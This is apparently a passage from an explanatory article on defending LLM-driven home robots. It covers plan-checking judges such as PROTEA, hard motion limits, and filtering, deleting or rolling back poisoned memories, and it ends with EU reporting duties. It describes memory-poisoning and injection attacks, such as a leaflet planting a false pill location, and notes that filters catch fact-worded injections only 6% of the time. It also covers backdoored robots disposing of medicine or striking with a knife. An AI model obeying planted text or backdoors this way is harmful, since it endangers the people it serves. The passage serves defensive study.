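To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into plans for household activities in VirtualHome. They compared it with a simpler check in which the same model judged the whole plan at once. Low precision here means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed attacks:

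| Model acting as judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these models, PROTEA raised more false alarms than the simpler check and caught about as many attacks or slightly fewer. The models sometimes flagged a robot for switching off one light and then turning on another. PROTEA did help Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which had missed many harmful plans. With the simpler check, Phi-4 had caught only 50.7% of harmful plans.

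Throwing away important belongings was the hardest kind of harm to detect. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a plan for serving coffee also included putting medicine in a box and throwing the box away. A judge has to keep track of what is in the box to recognise the harm. The robot carried out the plan, so the demonstration shows that the attack is physically possible but doesn't show that PROTEA can stop it.

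*LEASH* (2026) proposes an extra check just before a step that may be irreversible. One gate checks the whole task, another checks each action, and a third pauses a long skill partway through. In the medicine example, the third gate could pause the robot while it holds the box over the bin. If the gate rejects the step, the planner can choose a safer one or end the task. SafeGate instead halts the robot permanently when it detects a violation during a task, so an attacker who could trigger a violation could stop the pills from arriving.

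### Limits that text can't change

RoboGuard, SafeGate and PROTEA all use a language model to recognise danger. A motor controller can enforce simpler limits without one. It can cap the speed in the planner's commands at a maximum set by the manufacturer. It can limit the gripper's force in the same way, and keep the robot away from the stairs if it has reliable position data.

Speed limits work well because a moving object's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², rises with the square of its speed. A 30-kilogram robot has 15 joules at one metre a second and 3.75 joules at half that speed. The limit works the same way whether an owner's order, a leaflet or a backdoor causes the robot to try to move too fast. It also works for a vision-language-action model with no written plan to inspect.

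Huang and colleagues describe more elaborate systems that calculate which states a robot could reach by taking an action, and block the action if any of those states falls outside a safe set.

These limits have to be kept where an attacker can't rewrite them. Qu and colleagues unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on its consumer robots, so a software restriction offers little protection once an intruder controls the software around it. A limit in a separate controller that accepts only signed updates would be harder to remove.

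Force limits also can't make every tool safe. In a demonstration by Al Nahian and colleagues, a backdoored robot brought a knife down on a plastic hand. A force limit low enough to make that harmless would probably also stop the robot from cutting an apple.

### Safe actions that nobody wanted

The trip to the hall cupboard would pass nearly all of these checks. The robot moves slowly through a clear hallway, opens a door and hurts nobody. The harm comes later, if the man doesn't get his pills. SafeGate does check a task's consequences, but it could predict this one only if it had information that the box isn't in the cupboard, and the leaflet gives the cupboard as the box's location.

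The manufacturer could add a rule that the pills must reach the bedroom by 21:30. Temporal logic can express such a deadline, and the robot could alert someone if it missed the deadline. That would catch the failed delivery, but not a robot that delivered the pills on time and then unlocked the front door for a burglar. To block that, the gate needs a list of what the owner has allowed, which AuthGuard-R provides.

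### Keeping false memories out

Once the man knows something is wrong, he needs to find the leaflet's claim in the robot's memory and remove it. It would be easier if the robot had never saved the claim. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested AM-Sentry, a defence that checks memories before a software assistant saves them and again when it retrieves them.

The GhostWriter attack closely resembles the leaflet. In one example, an email falsely states that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the user's message to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, undefended assistants saved the planted text in about 98% of trials. The text changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

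Ordinary injection filters rarely caught false statements. ChatGPT, prompted to look for injections, detected 85% of attacks worded as instructions but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind.

AM-Sentry has three policies for deciding what to save. The loosest asks a language model whether the memory would be useful. The middle one has the model score its usefulness *u*, its reliability *r*, how clearly trusted its origin is, *o*, and how much its type resembles an instruction, *t*. It then calculates:

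*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

The assistant saves the memory if *U* is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score, *V*, is below 0.6. These formulas have a serious gap because a fact has *t* = 0, which makes its vulnerability score zero even if it comes from a stranger. If the model rates the leaflet's claim as essential (*u* = 1) and completely unreliable (*r* = 0), *U* is 0.6, so the robot saves it.

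The strictest policy uses seven scores and rejects a memory outright if it seems too likely to change the assistant's behaviour. A second model then checks whether the attacker's text has manipulated the first model. The rejection rule would probably block the leaflet's text, and perhaps also the man's own note on the fridge.

With this policy, assistants running on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash saved an average of 15% of the planted memories. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model of the sort that might run inside a robot, saved 77%.

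The retrieval check then drops memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With both checks in place, whole attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the first three models and 20% with Llama.

Usefulness fell only slightly. With one memory system, scores for answering questions about a simulated working week generally dropped by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests covered only emails and calendar invitations, and the attackers didn't adapt to AM-Sentry. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

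*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which penalising untrusted sources more heavily made answers more accurate but could also exclude true information. A home robot could lose more true information this way, because it learns much of what it knows from unsigned notes and things people say in passing.

### Deleting a memory and everything made from it

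The retrieval check keeps a false memory away from the planner but doesn't delete it. Deleting it can be hard because by Thursday the robot may have a summary of Monday that mentions the hall cupboard, a record of Tuesday's trip and a saved procedure for fetching the pills. Lin and colleagues warn that removing only the visible entry can leave copies in summaries, search indexes and learned lessons. In one study they describe, removing harmful skills from an agent restored little of its lost performance. Also removing the skills later derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

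To find these copies, the robot needs provenance records that show which entries each summary came from. LinEra, a system in the survey, records every source that was in the model's input when it wrote a summary. Deleting a source then makes everything derived from it unreadable.

This can destroy a lot of useful memory. In a test on ten long conversations, the researchers deleted 1% of the turns. When the model had summarised whole sessions, the deletion erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions from what remained fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased only 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A robot that writes many small summaries would therefore lose much less memory when cleaned than one that writes a single summary of the day.

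Expiry dates can remove a false memory without anyone having to find it. If the robot discards unconfirmed facts after a week, the leaflet's claim will disappear, but the robot could make seven wrong trips first. It would also forget true facts that nobody had confirmed. Some systems keep memories that they use often. Lin and colleagues warn that this can preserve malicious entries while useful ones disappear. Since the man asks for his pills every night, such a system might never discard the claim.

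*Rollback* restores a saved copy of the whole memory from an earlier date. If the leaflet arrived on Monday and the man restores Sunday's copy, the claim and all summaries of it disappear. The robot also loses everything else it has learned since Sunday, including a real change to his prescription. Someone has to know when the claim arrived to choose the right copy.

An old copy may bring back things that the man has deliberately deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as follows:

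restored memory = *P*(old memory)

Here *P* applies all current deletions and access rules to the old copy. Without this step, restoring Sunday's memory could also restore a former carer's access. Rolling back the robot's memory cannot recover medicine it has already thrown away.

More selective methods keep later memories that don't depend on the false one and recompute the rest. Lin and colleagues report that one such method made recovery faster and cheaper, but some faults came back.

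The man could test the deletion by asking the robot where his pill box is. A right answer wouldn't prove that every copy of the memory is gone, because a different question might retrieve a remaining one. Lin and colleagues suggest asking a fixed set of questions before deletion, to check that they retrieve the memory, and again afterward, to check that they no longer do. He should throw out the leaflet first, or the robot may read it again.

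### What a reset leaves behind

A factory reset erases the robot's local memory, but the manufacturer may keep another copy online. The Eiliko toy's memory, for example, was on the company's servers, so resetting only the toy might not have erased it.

A backdoored model usually survives a reset. Altered *firmware*, the low-level software that runs the hardware, may survive too, because firmware often carries out the reset. The altered firmware could report a successful reset but leave the attacker's program in place, much as Yarbo's robots restored files that their owners had deleted. Reinstalling firmware that the manufacturer has signed is more reliable, with a protected chip checking the signature each time the robot starts.

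The table summarises what each measure can remove:

| Measure | Poisoned memory | Copies and summaries | Backdoored model | Altered firmware | Useful memory lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before saving | Blocks some, removes none | Blocks some, removes none | No | No | True facts from distrusted sources |
| Check at retrieval | Hides some | Hides some | No | No | True memories that the check rejects |
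| Expiry | Yes, eventually | Only if they expire too | No | No | Old facts that are still true |
| Deletion using recorded sources | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | No | No | Other memories derived from the same source |
| Rollback | Yes, if the copy is old enough | Yes, within the restored memory | No | No | Everything learned since the copy |
| Factory reset | Yes, if it includes online copies | Yes, if it includes online copies | Usually not | Usually not | Everything |
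| Clean replacement model | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Signed firmware reinstalled | No | No | Only if it includes a clean model | Usually | None, unless it also erases the memory |

If an intruder may have altered several parts of a robot's system, the manufacturer should repair the firmware first, then replace the model, and clean the memory last. Altered firmware could undo the other repairs, and a backdoored model could write new false memories.

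A reset would probably also make the robot easier to poison again for a while, because planted instructions worked best on empty memories in the *MemoryDojo* experiments.

### Who has to tell the owner?

The man can do these things only if he knows there is a problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Under the Act as adopted, this duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

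A manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours to the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send them a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, but the deadline for the final report is different.

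It isn't clear whether a poisoned memory would count as a vulnerability, which the Act defines as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The leaflet's claim exploits a flaw in the robot, which saves a stranger's statement without its source and later acts on it. A recital on high-risk AI systems also lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks among AI-specific vulnerabilities. But the manufacturer could reply that the robot is supposed to read notes and that this one happened to be false.

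The incident rules might fit better if the attack damaged the integrity of important data or functions, as a false pill location arguably does. A manufacturer might still consider an attack that misled a single robot not severe enough to report.

A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Azdoufal's accidental access to thousands of DJI vacuums and DARKNAVY's demonstrations probably wouldn't qualify. The reporting deadlines start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. If the man thinks the wrong trips are a glitch and resets the robot, he may erase the evidence before the company hears of the problem.
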